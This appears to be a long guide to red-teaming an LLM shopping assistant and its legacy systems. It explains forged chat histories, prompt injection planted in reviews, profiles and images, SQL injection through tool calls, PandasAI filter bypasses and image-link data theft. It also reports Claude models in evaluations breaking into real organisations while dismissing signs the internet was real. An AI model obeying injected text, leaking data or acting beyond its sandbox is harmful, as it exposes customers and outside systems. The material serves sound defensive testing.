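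But the method doesn't show how hard it is to manipulate the model. If the retailer needs three months to replace the shared account, it will want to know whether an attacker could take over the assistant in an hour. Managers may also dismiss a finding that begins with "suppose the model is hostile", and will find it harder to dismiss a demonstration in which a product review leads to a refund.

The testers should start with the software that carries out the model's tool requests, then spend the remaining time on prompts. By then they will know which requests would do harm, so they can look for prompts that produce them.

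### Comparing the diagram with the running system

The red team starts work by comparing the data flow diagram with the running system, because the diagram may not show tools that developers added later.

In one engagement, Mandiant's testers simply asked an AI agent for a detailed list of its internal capabilities, tools, scripts and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). Mandiant warns that an attacker could use such an answer to map everything the agent can reach without probing for flaws. But it accepts that an agent may need to reveal some of its capabilities, so the list isn't necessarily a failure.

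Suppose the retailer's assistant lists a tool that exports a whole day's orders, but the diagram doesn't show it. A developer may have added it for a trial and forgotten to remove it, or the model may have made it up. The testers can check the tool definitions that the chat service sends to the model and then search the logs for calls to the tool. They should check the definitions and logs even when the assistant's list matches the diagram, because the model may have left something out.

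The testers can't question the old order system in this way, so they have to find out which programs log in to it and which addresses it contacts, preferably over a week or more to catch jobs that run only occasionally. They might discover that a nightly report set up by a former employee runs under the same shared account as the assistant. Before the attacks start, the retailer should add any such discovery to the diagram, and to the register if it creates a new assumption.

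### Manual and automated testing

Human testers are good at adapting. A tester who sees the name of a database table in an error message can use it in the next attack, even if nobody planned for that. But people are slow, and each prompt needs repeated trials.

As the work of Microsoft's AI red team grew, fully manual testing became impractical, so the team developed PyRIT, an open-source Python framework that it now uses heavily. The team says PyRIT has helped it find serious weaknesses faster and cover more kinds of risk, though this is its assessment of its own tool. Microsoft still relies on human judgement and creativity, which PyRIT is meant to supplement.

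A typical automated test uses a program that sends a list of attack prompts to the product and scores each reply. The program may translate or reword the prompts first. Scoring is easy if success means that particular text appears in a log, but much harder if a program has to determine whether the assistant gave improper advice. In that case, people need to check a sample of the program's decisions.

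Sinha and colleagues find that most tools for AI red-teaming are research code without regular maintenance and leave much of the software around the model untested. Conventional testers have better-maintained tool collections, such as Metasploit. The retailer's team will probably need both kinds of tool. It could use conventional scanners to find easy flaws in the old system, explore the assistant by hand, and then automate variations on the attacks that look promising.

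### Permission, test data and people

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so testers need written authorisation before they start. Conventional red teams include this authorisation in their rules of engagement, which also set the scope, the threat model, the limits on the testers and the terms for publishing what they find.

The retailer can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. An outside company runs its model, and other companies may host its servers or process its payments. According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect security research done in good faith. The retailer should therefore get the model provider's agreement. Otherwise, the provider might suspend the retailer's account during the exercise.

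The rules should also name the person who will report any flaws found in someone else's product. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from language models, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw, which better coordination might have prevented.

The testers need at least two customer accounts, a staff account and an account that can post reviews. The payment cards on these accounts shouldn't be able to move real money, and the delivery addresses should belong to the retailer.

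The made-up order in the second customer account should have an address that contains a unique marker, such as "Flat 7Q-3381". The testers can then prove a leak without reading real customers' data. The marker also shows that the address came from the order system, since a language model asked for a stranger's address may invent a convincing one. The testers should also search for altered versions of the marker, because an attacker can ask the model to spell an address backwards.

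The rules must also include conditions for stopping. The testers should stop if they see a real customer's data, the order system slows down for shoppers, they find signs of a real intruder or traffic goes to an unexpected address. Someone with the authority to halt the exercise must be available throughout. Afterwards, the testers remove the malicious reviews, test accounts and altered conversations, because a forgotten review could keep manipulating the assistant for months.

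The team needs people who can attack models and others who can attack web applications and databases. Sinha and colleagues suggest adding AI specialists to a conventional red team or security specialists to an AI red team. At the retailer, a programmer who remembers why the order system works as it does would save a lot of time. Majumdar and colleagues would also involve non-technical staff. A fraud investigator may well know more than any hacker about how people abuse refunds.

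### Checking isolation before automated attackers run

An automated attacker may be a script that follows a fixed list of steps or an agent that chooses its own next step. An agent can discover routes that nobody thought to include, and some of them may lead outside the test's limits.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the test machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

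Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 earlier runs, and traced them to six of those runs. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the activity. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

The isolation of the test machines was itself a security assumption, and checking their connections could have shown it was false. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Its later assessment puts more blame on the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to complete the task. But Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and a blocked connection works regardless of what the model believes.

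Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the only permitted connection should be to the model's own API. Before the main runs, the testers should have the model try to escape under close human supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way to finish the task. The prompt should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment that may be false.

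The retailer's testers would have to check two ways out of the staging copy. One is the machine that runs the attacking agent. From that machine and every other machine in the copy, they should try to contact an outside server of their own and confirm that the attempt fails. The other is the product's own tools, which might send real emails or refunds. Even a simple script could trigger those, so the testers need to connect the tools to dummy services before testing. They should also choose names for fictional targets carefully, since one of Anthropic's fictional targets had the same name as a real company's website.

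Isolation isn't always possible. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, its testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic therefore also recommends a monitor that watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alerts a person and ends any run that leaves the agreed scope. Watching only the reasoning would be risky. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on records of its own incidents, the monitor missed one because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

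## Testing what reaches the model

The first two assumptions in the retailer's register concern the model's input. A1 is that the conversation history is genuine, and A2 is that text the model reads cannot direct the product. To test either one, the red team needs a log of the exact input the model received, because the chat window shows only part of it.

### A forged conversation history

Each message in a model's input carries a label for its role. A system message usually holds the application developers' instructions, a user message holds what the customer typed, and an assistant message holds what the model wrote earlier. Model developers train models to give system messages the most weight. A customer who edits the conversation stored in their browser can forge assistant messages and perhaps the retailer's system messages too.

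The tester needs an intercepting proxy, a program that can capture and change traffic between the browser and the server. The tester logs in as an ordinary customer, has a short conversation and captures the next request. They resend it unchanged to confirm that the chat service accepts a repeated request. Then they alter one harmless detail in an earlier assistant message, such as the colour of a jacket, and send the request again. If the altered message appears in the logged input under the assistant's label, A1 is false. The model's answer doesn't matter, because a model that ignores the change today might rely on it after an update.

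The tester then tries other changes one at a time, adding a system message, deleting a refusal, inventing a tool result and sending a history that belongs to a second account. A chat service that removes forged system messages may still accept forged assistant messages, so one blocked attempt doesn't show that the others will be blocked.

These steps can refute A1, but they don't show how much harm a forgery could do. To find out, the tester inserts a message in which the assistant appears to have confirmed the customer's identity, then asks it to change the delivery address on an order in the second test account. The tester also makes the same request with the genuine history. If the address changes only with the forged history, the forgery caused the change. If it changes both times, the forgery wasn't needed, and A6, the assumption that the assistant can do only what its user may do, is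 false.

Daniels and Muneer (2026) describe in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* how their colleagues at Mandiant tested a banking chatbot before its release. The testers quickly found an exposed API endpoint, an address where the application accepts requests from other programs. They used it to carry out an SQL injection and gain remote control of the database server.

The testers also intercepted the chat history, which went back to the server as JSON, an easily edited text format. They added fake system messages to it. The model treated the false history as fact and disregarded its main instructions, so the testers could make unauthorised changes to accounts.

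Either flaw would have been serious alone, because the testers could take over the database server without the model and forge the history without SQL. A model better at resisting hostile documents might not have helped, because models are supposed to follow system messages and this one couldn't check who had written them. Daniels and Muneer don't say whose accounts the testers changed. If the accounts belonged to other people, the bank's account system had also failed to check who was making the request.

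### Signing the history

Daniels and Muneer recommend that the application verify the history with a cryptographic signature such as an HMAC, a short code that the server calculates from the text and a secret key. The server sends this code to the browser along with the history. When the browser sends both back, the server recalculates the code and rejects the request if the two codes don't match. A customer who edits the text can't produce the matching code without the key.

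Another recommended defense is for the application to drop any privileged message, such as a system message, that arrives from the user's side, and for the server to add the real instructions itself. This protects the first request in a conversation, when there is no signed history to check. The signature is still necessary because a forged assistant message isn't privileged and would pass this filter.

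If the server signs each message separately, a customer can delete a refusal or rearrange the conversation. The signature therefore has to cover the whole history, along with the account and the conversation it belongs to. Even then, a customer can send back an earlier, shorter version of the same conversation and continue from there. To prevent that, the server has to record which version is the latest.

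A valid signature shows that the server produced the history, but the contents may still be false. If a customer talks the assistant into writing that it has confirmed their identity, the server will sign that sentence with everything else. The customer's newest message has no signature and may contain a direct prompt injection. In the case where Mandiant found conversations stored in the browser's history, signing would have exposed tampering but would not have prevented theft of the conversations.

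Signing takes little code, and the main ongoing work is keeping the key safe and replacing it from time to time. The retailer could instead keep the history on the server, which would also stop customers from returning to an earlier version. This would add little privacy risk because the chat service already logs every conversation.

### Where outsiders can place text

A2 concerns text from people who may never open the chat window. The team first lists every channel through which an outsider can get text into the model's input.

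| Channel | How an outsider places text there | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, comments and web pages | Publishes something that the product later retrieves | A review of a kettle |
| Email | Writes to an address whose messages the model reads | A complaint that an assistant summarises for staff |
| Shared documents | Shares a file, or edits one that many people can change | A product sheet that a supplier maintains |
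| Profiles and other stored fields | Fills in a field, or uses a flaw to change somebody else's | A gift message in the old order system |
| Images and other files | Hides text in a file that the model can read | A photograph of damaged goods, if the model ever examines it |
| Tool results | Controls part of what a tool returns | A status message from a courier |
| Tool descriptions | Supplies a tool and later changes it | An outside parcel-tracking service |

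Testers can easily forget tool descriptions, which a model reads to choose between tools. Microsoft (2025) warns that a third-party tool may change after a user has approved it. Stored fields are the main worry in legacy code. For example, customers have typed gift messages into the order system for twelve years, and nobody had a reason to check them for instructions to a language model.

In one exercise, Mandiant's testers put instructions in an image that the application displayed at one pixel by one pixel. A person looking at the screen could not see the instructions, but the model read and followed them, so a screenshot does not reliably show what a model received.

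In another exercise, the testers found that they could edit another user's profile by changing a user ID, an old kind of permission flaw. They stored an instruction in the profile that made the product's AI agent email them private data every time the victim logged in. The agent turned a flaw that would otherwise have let an attacker alter a profile into a continuing leak from a single edit. Correcting the permission check would stop new edits of this kind, but the stored instruction would remain until somebody deleted it.

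NVIDIA's AI red team has assessed dozens of applications and commonly finds that too many people can write to the store of documents a product searches during retrieval. If the store includes a user's email, an outsider can add to it by sending the user a message. The outsider can aim the text at one person or one subject, which makes the attack very hard to detect. NVIDIA says this is often an early step in a longer attack, which may end with false answers on a chosen topic or the theft of personal documents. The team also finds permission failures that let users read documents they shouldn't see.

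### Testing whether the text can direct the product

For each channel, the tester first plants a harmless but unusual phrase, asks a question that should bring the text into the model's input, and checks the log for the phrase. Without this step, a failed attack is hard to interpret. If a review containing an attack has no effect, the model may have read it and ignored its instruction, or retrieval may never have selected it. An attacker can improve the odds of selection by writing a review that closely matches a common question, so the tester should try that too.

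Next, the testers choose an action that leaves a trace and does no damage, such as changing the delivery address on a test order to another address the retailer owns. Before anyone plants an instruction, the tester playing the customer asks an ordinary question about the product several times to check that the assistant doesn't change the address anyway. Then a colleague plants the instruction in a review, and the tester repeats the question. When an attempt fails, the colleague rewords the instruction or moves it to another part of the text.

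A2 is false if the order system's log shows that the address was changed to the one specified in the review. The assistant quoting the instruction isn't enough to refute it. A review might also cause the assistant to recommend a rival shop. The retailer would probably want to know about this, but bad advice needs its own entry in the register because only an action can refute A2.

The assistant's reply may contain no hint of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The attackers usually had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final response. In one of the 41 scenarios, a marketing email contained an instruction for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as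 read and leave it out of a summary, so that if the attack succeeded, the user received a summary that looked normal.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

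These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while an attacker writing a product review would have to guess both. On the other hand, each participant had only one turn and couldn't build up an attack over several.

### Microsoft's rule about untrusted input

In various red-teaming operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues have used instructions hidden in documents to change the behaviour of Microsoft's products and extract private data. Their rule is that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, so designers must assume that any private data in the input may appear in the output.

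They base the rule on what they regard as fundamental limitations of language models. One theoretical result they cite is that if a model has any chance of producing an output, however small, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. This doesn't mean an attacker can find that prompt or fit it into a product review, so the rule is more useful as a design principle than as a forecast.

At the retailer, the team would list every tool request the model could make after reading a malicious review and decide whether each would be acceptable. Looking up the current customer's order might be acceptable, but ordinary code has to block any request to change the address on a stranger's order. The team would do the same for any data that could appear in the output. If the input includes the customer's address alongside the review, the output could include it too, so the product could leave the address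 out of the input until a task requires it.

Testing A2 is useful even though the rule assumes the answer. The test shows which channels reach the model, how much effort an attack takes and whether anyone notices it.

### Do newer models make the test unnecessary?

Newer models follow injected instructions much less often than older ones, so a retailer might think it can stop testing A2. One article in The Decoder is titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The evidence comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in which Anthropic reports tests of its own model. These results are for the model with extended thinking, meaning it writes out some reasoning before it acts.

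| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes in 129 scenarios |

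This is a large improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8, against which 31.5% of attempts succeeded in the browsing test without safeguards. But Anthropic recorded zero successes in its own product with two added safeguards, one that inspects incoming material for injected instructions and one that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. A retailer that builds an assistant on the same model can't assume its assistant will have these safeguards. In the coding test without safeguards, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

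Anthropic notes that its attackers had advantages most real attackers lack, including repeated attempts and practice on the test scenarios. But in the coding test, the attacking tool had practised on earlier models, and a tool trained against Opus 5 might have done better.

Anthropic also ran a newer benchmark of 1,130 attacks, which grew out of the public competition. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may still be vulnerable to new ones.

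In OpenAI's tests, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A model that resists attacks typed into the chat window may therefore be much weaker against attacks in text that it retrieves. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to make its models more robust, as it explains in *GPT-Red* (2026). Sol's low failure rate against GPT-Red is less surprising than it would be against an unfamiliar attacker.

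The choice of attacks can change the ranking of closely related models. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, had an average attack success rate of 2.94%, lower than Sol's. On the benchmark that Anthropic used, Luna did far worse than Sol, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface the success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

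Both companies have released newer models since, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol. Some of the latest comparisons come from Gray Swan, an outside security company that publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's figures for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says that it funds these evaluations independently, but it has ties to the industry, since Anthropic used a Gray Swan tool for its coding and computer-use tests.

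PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor is a security vendor and has an interest in such findings, but its results and Gray Swan's are both evidence that the problem remains.

The best models have become much harder to manipulate, as the optimists say, and the retailer should consider this when it chooses one. A cheaper or open model may provide far less protection. The retailer still has to test its own product, because the published figures come from other people's scenarios, with different tools, standing instructions and channels.

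### Repairs for A2 and their costs

None of the available repairs makes A2 true, so the retailer has to combine several. Microsoft (2025) says it combines isolating untrusted text, detecting injected instructions and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

The most direct fix is to restrict who can write to the material the model reads. NVIDIA suggests keeping outside email in a separate source and letting users choose to search only their own documents, their organisation's or everything. It also recommends tightly controlled collections for subjects such as personnel policy. These restrictions can remove features people want. An assistant that excludes outside email can't summarise a whole day's messages, and if the retailer stopped its assistant from reading reviews, customers couldn't ask it whether other buyers found a pair of shoes too small.

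Filters have a different drawback, which is that they can stop the agent from doing its task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers a study that included PromptGuard, a tool that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack on a small model, the agent with this filter finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because the filter had also discarded the data the agent needed. An attacker who only wanted to stop an assistant from working could exploit this.

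Developers can also retrain a model on the attacks that testers find, but training on more attacks doesn't necessarily give a stronger defence. In the study, researchers retrained one copy of the small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool, then tried new attacks on both. In the worst case, the copy trained on more attacks failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed in 11.

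The researchers think this is partly because attack tools reuse a trick once it works, so the larger collection was mostly the same few attacks in different words. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen tasks with known weaknesses, but they saw the same pattern in three of their four setups. If the retailer uses its testers' findings to adjust a filter, it should make sure the findings cover many different techniques.

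The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. The retrained model completed ordinary tasks slightly more often than the original. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

Other repairs limit what a manipulated agent can do. Microsoft advises giving an agent privileges only when it needs them and removing them after each use. The retailer's chat service could withhold the refund and address tools whenever the model's input contains a review. A customer who asked about reviews and then wanted a refund would have to start a new conversation, which is a minor inconvenience.

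Microsoft also recommends asking the user to verify risky actions, as a last line of defence. The chat service's own code should display the request, with the actual address or amount, because a manipulated model could write a misleading description. Customers who see these requests too often will start approving them without reading them, so the retailer should use them only for actions that are hard to undo.

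## Testing the existing code connected to the model

Three assumptions in the retailer's register concern the software around the model. A3 is that what the model passes to old code is safe for that code. A4 is that model output is inert when displayed or logged, and A5 is that outsiders can reach older components only as intended.

A3 and A4 fail when text from the model enters an interpreter, meaning any program that treats some of the text it receives as commands, such as a database engine or web browser. To test A3 and A4, the red team lists every place where model output enters an interpreter, sends hostile values directly to each place, and then checks whether an attacker could deliver the same values through the conversation.

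### Finding where text becomes a command

The quickest way to build the list is to search the source code for functions that run a database query, start another program, execute text as code or build a web page. The testers then trace the values passed to each function back to their source. If any come from the model's tool requests, its replies or the conversation logs, the testers add that place in the code to the list. The retailer's list might look like this:

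| Interpreter | Text from the model or the conversation | Harmless test value | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | The order number in a tool request | A surname with an apostrophe | A syntax error in the database log |
| Command line that starts the image converter | The name of an uploaded file | A file name with a space in it | The converter looks for two files |
| Customer's browser | The assistant's reply | A word marked as bold in HTML, the language of web pages | The word appears in bold |
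| Employee's browser | The logged conversation | The same marked word | The word appears in bold on the log page |
| Spreadsheet of refunds | The reason for a refund, as the model worded it | A simple sum written as a formula | The cell shows the answer |

These values are harmless, but each shows whether the interpreter acts on part of the text. Bold text in the chat window may be deliberate, so the testers have to find out what else it will accept.

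The testers can send the values directly with the small program that stands in for the model and issues whatever tool requests they type. They should do this before sending the values through the chat, because a model often tidies the values it passes on. It may drop a stray apostrophe or correct what looks like a typing error, and a tester who used only the chat window would then conclude that the old code was safe.

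When the testers move to the conversation, they record what the customer typed, what the tool request contained and what the interpreter received. If the apostrophe disappears on the way, they need to know whether ordinary code or the model removed it, because the code will remove it every time but the model may not.

### The order lookup

Suppose the retailer's programmers wrote the order lookup by joining pieces of text.

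```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = '" + order_number + "'"
```

For order 10442, the database receives this command.

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = '10442'
```

The database reads the single quotation marks as the start and end of the value, so the lookup is safe only if the value itself contains none.

For twelve years, nobody could exploit the programmers' shortcut through the order page, because the server code behind the page rejected anything except digits, and a string of digits can't contain a quotation mark. A check in the customer's browser alone would not have been enough, because a customer can bypass it.

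The chat service skips the check because it calls the lookup directly, not through the order page. A customer might ask where their parcel is and say the order is under O'Brien. The model has to supply an order number to the lookup, and it may supply the surname instead.

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = 'O'Brien'
```

The database reads only the letter O as the value and parses the rest of the surname as part of the command, which causes a syntax error. The error shows that text entered by a customer can become part of the command. An attacker could replace the end of the surname with valid SQL, and the database would run it with the rights of the shared account, which can read and change every order.

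The developers may have told the model that an order number has five digits, and this guardrail will work most of the time. But an attacker can tell the model that this order number is unusual, ask it to copy the number exactly and have it try again. If the chat service passes database errors back to the model, the attacker can also ask what went wrong, which isn't possible with a web form.

The repair is a parameterised query.

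```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?"
database.execute(query, [order_number])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the value, which the program sends separately. If the value is O'Brien, the database looks for an order with that number and finds none. The testers then retry their earlier values and expect the database to find no order for any of them.

Adding the digit check to the chat service would be quicker, and the retailer could do it the same day. But the query would remain unsafe for the next program that calls it.

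The testers should check the limits of parameterised queries. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name, so if the assistant can sort orders by date or price, the chat service should pick the column from a fixed list. A value that one program saves safely can also do harm later. For example, a nightly report may paste a saved gift message into its own query. The testers should therefore leave their test values in the database until the overnight jobs have run. Parameterised queries also do nothing for A6, since a stranger's order number is a valid value.

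The retailer's flaw resembles those Mandiant found in chatbot order lookups. Mandiant reports "multiple cases" but not how many products it tested, so the rate can't be calculated. In the banking chatbot, by contrast, the testers sent their SQL to an exposed endpoint and didn't need the chat window.

Programmers still introduce SQL injection flaws in new code written for assistants. *CVE-2026-4996 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records one in an extension to PandasAI, a library for asking questions about data. The affected functions fetch, change and delete stored documents and past answers.

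The dangerous interpreter may also be inside a framework that the developers installed and never read. Microsoft (2026) found such a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its own framework for connecting models to tools. A single prompt made an agent open the calculator on the machine that ran it, which is a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could run harmful programs. The agent had worked as designed, choosing a tool and passing values into code. A search of the retailer's own source code would miss a flaw like this, so the testers should also search the libraries it uses.

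### When the model writes the program

At the retailer, the model only fills in values. Other products let the model write whole programs, and the PandasAI library is the best-documented example of how this can be exploited. A user asks a question in plain language, such as which five countries have the highest sales. The library has a language model write Python or SQL code to answer it, runs that code and returns the result. CERT/CC, a centre that helps researchers and software makers deal with reported flaws, says in *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) that the library implicitly trusted the generated code. Anyone who could type a question could therefore try to run their own code with the same rights as the product.

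The developers of PandasAI knew about the danger and filtered the code before running it. For example, they let the code load only certain modules, which are ready-made pieces of Python. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains how the company's AI red team got past the filter while reviewing an internal analytics product.

The main weakness was that permitted modules load other modules. The filter blocked the module that gives access to the operating system, but parts of pandas, the permitted library for handling tables, load that module. Generated code could reach it through pandas without importing it directly.

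A filter of this kind also checks the code before it runs, so it can miss a forbidden word that the code assembles from harmless-looking pieces while running. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the generated code did this and also added an entry to the filter's list of permitted names. It could change the list because the code and the list were part of the same running program.

In that example, the testers replaced the model with a few lines of code that returned the same hostile program whatever the question. When they asked about sales by country, the program got past the filter and opened the calculator. This let them show that the filter was inadequate without having to manipulate a real model.

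NVIDIA also showed that an attacker could deliver such code in a question. The question had to get past a guardrail that restricted the topic, survive two steps that extracted the data and the type of chart, and make the model write the hostile code. The code then had to escape the filter and run an encoded command. The attacker needed access only to the chat prompt.

### Repairing the filter, then replacing it

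NVIDIA's timeline for this flaw, which has the catalogue number CVE-2024-12366, covers almost two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | An outside researcher publicly reports the initial issue |
| 27 June 2024 | NVIDIA reports further problems to the maintainers of PandasAI |
| 16 July 2024 | The maintainers release repairs for the attack NVIDIA had shown them |
| 22 October 2024 | NVIDIA asks CERT/CC to coordinate the disclosure |
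| 20 November 2024 | PandasAI confirms that its repairs deal with the first attack |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA sends an updated attack that gets past them |
| 11 February 2025 | CERT/CC publishes the flaw |

Other people also found flaws in the library. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) lists one that let an attacker run code through the prompt function, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) lists another in the function that was supposed to detect jailbreaks. A security check also handles the attacker's text, and it can have flaws like any other code.

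An attacker could also put instructions in the data instead of typing the question. *CVE-2024-23752* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a data table that contained an English description of the code the attacker wanted. PandasAI generated the code and ran it. A supplier could have attacked a company this way by sending it a spreadsheet to analyse.

The maintainers' release notes, listed in Safety's *Pandasai*, show how hard it is to repair such a filter one trick at a time. Version 2.2.10 blocked four pieces of text, including "os", the name of the operating-system module. The hostile code that NVIDIA published for its stand-in model contains none of the four, so blocking them would not have stopped it. Version 2.2.15 later had to stop the filter from rejecting harmless phrases such as "through osmosis".

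By the time the flaw was public, the maintainers had added a stricter security setting, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code), and an agent that uses a language model to judge whether code is safe. NVIDIA considers the agent a useful extra layer that attackers can still get past, and the sandbox the only reliable boundary. NVIDIA has some interest in this conclusion because it recommends its own products for sandboxing, but the repair history supports the conclusion.

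PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* describes a sandbox that runs the code in a container (a closed-off environment with its own files), without network access and with limits on computing resources. The library doesn't use the sandbox automatically, so developers have to install a separate package, start the sandbox and pass it to the library with the question. The documentation strongly recommends the sandbox for public products and untrusted users.

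*Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* (Eric-b, 2026) reports that version 3 of PandasAI dropped the old checks on generated code as part of the move to sandboxes, but left the sandbox off by default. If so, a developer who upgraded and kept the default settings would have had neither protection. Eric-b is a pseudonymous contributor to a vulnerability database, but the library's instructions confirm that the sandbox is optional. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) lists code injection in the same function in versions up to 3.0.0 and says the maintainers did not respond to the report.

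The severity scores are a poor guide here. An attacker could run code on the server through either flaw, but INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) rates the earlier one 9.8 out of 10, while the 2026 flaw has a score of 7.3 on the same scale.

The library's SQL code had a similar problem. OpenCVE (2026) describes a flaw in the function that decides whether an SQL query is safe, and says an attacker could use it to reach files outside the intended folder. It lists no fix from the maintainers.

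HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024) reports a failure similar to PandasAI's in an experimental package for LlamaIndex, another widely used framework. The package's two functions meant to run code safely also allowed only listed modules, including pandas, but an attacker could still run arbitrary code.

### Testing a sandbox

A product may not need model-written code. Developers may run such code to draw charts and, according to NVIDIA, sometimes extend this to calculations and database queries. NVIDIA recommends that the product instead identify what the user wants and call one of a fixed set of permitted functions. If the retailer wanted an assistant to report sales by country, a programmer could write the code for that report once. But staff could then no longer ask questions nobody had anticipated, which may be why they wanted the assistant.

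If the product runs generated code, the testers can give hostile code directly to the sandbox, as they would with any other interpreter. Pigment (2026), a business software company that built its own sandbox, was concerned that generated code might read sensitive data, call internal services, send data out, move further into the company's network or use up computing resources. The testers can write a simple test for each of these dangers, such as a program that tries to open a file outside the sandbox or one that asks for more memory than the limit allows.

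Pigment also had to let the code receive data, including large datasets, for the feature to be useful. Hostile code can access anything placed in the sandbox, so testers should look at what goes in as well as what can get out. NVIDIA recommends isolating each execution to limit the damage to one user or session. To test this isolation, a tester can leave a marked file in one account's session and look for it from another's.

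A sandbox can also provide incomplete protection. NVIDIA's *Sandbox for code execution* warns that the basic container supplied with one of the company's tools is "not fully secure". It strongly encourages users to set up a properly configured virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and to allow outside network access only where necessary.

### Replies that make a browser leak data

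Chat windows often display Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. An image reference in Markdown contains the address of a server, and the browser contacts that server as soon as it displays the reply.

An attacker can use images in the model's output to steal data without running a script. Suppose a reviewer writes a review that tells the retailer's assistant to end its answer with an image from the reviewer's server and to append the customer's delivery address to the image's URL. If the assistant complies, the customer's browser requests the image, and the reviewer's server logs the delivery address. The customer may see only a small or broken image.

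A link works in a similar way, except that the customer has to click it. The visible text can read "track your parcel" while the link's address contains the stolen data.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, published this technique in mid-2023, and NVIDIA still finds it in products. The company's red team lists it among its three most significant findings, along with running model-generated code and poor permissions on retrieved documents.

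To test A4, the testers set up a server and have the stand-in program return a reply containing an image from that server. If a request appears in the server's log, A4 is false. They should repeat this with a link, and with a script that would only change the page's title. Testing with the stand-in takes minutes and shows whether the browser would leak data. The testers then put the real model back and try to obtain the same reply through a review, with a made-up delivery address in the test customer's account, to find out who could cause such a leak.

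NVIDIA suggests four fixes. The product can send the browser a content security policy, which lists the sites the browser may load images from. It can show the full address of a link before opening it, or make links inactive so that customers have to copy them. It can remove Markdown, HTML and web addresses from the model's output. As a last resort, it can turn off all active content.

The image list is the obvious choice for the retailer, because its assistant only needs pictures from the retailer's own site. The testers should still check every site on the list, because an attacker can use any that lets outsiders host images and see who requests them. The list doesn't cover links, which the retailer would have to handle separately. Removing every web address would break parcel tracking, so the retailer might allow only links to its couriers.

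### Text that becomes dangerous later

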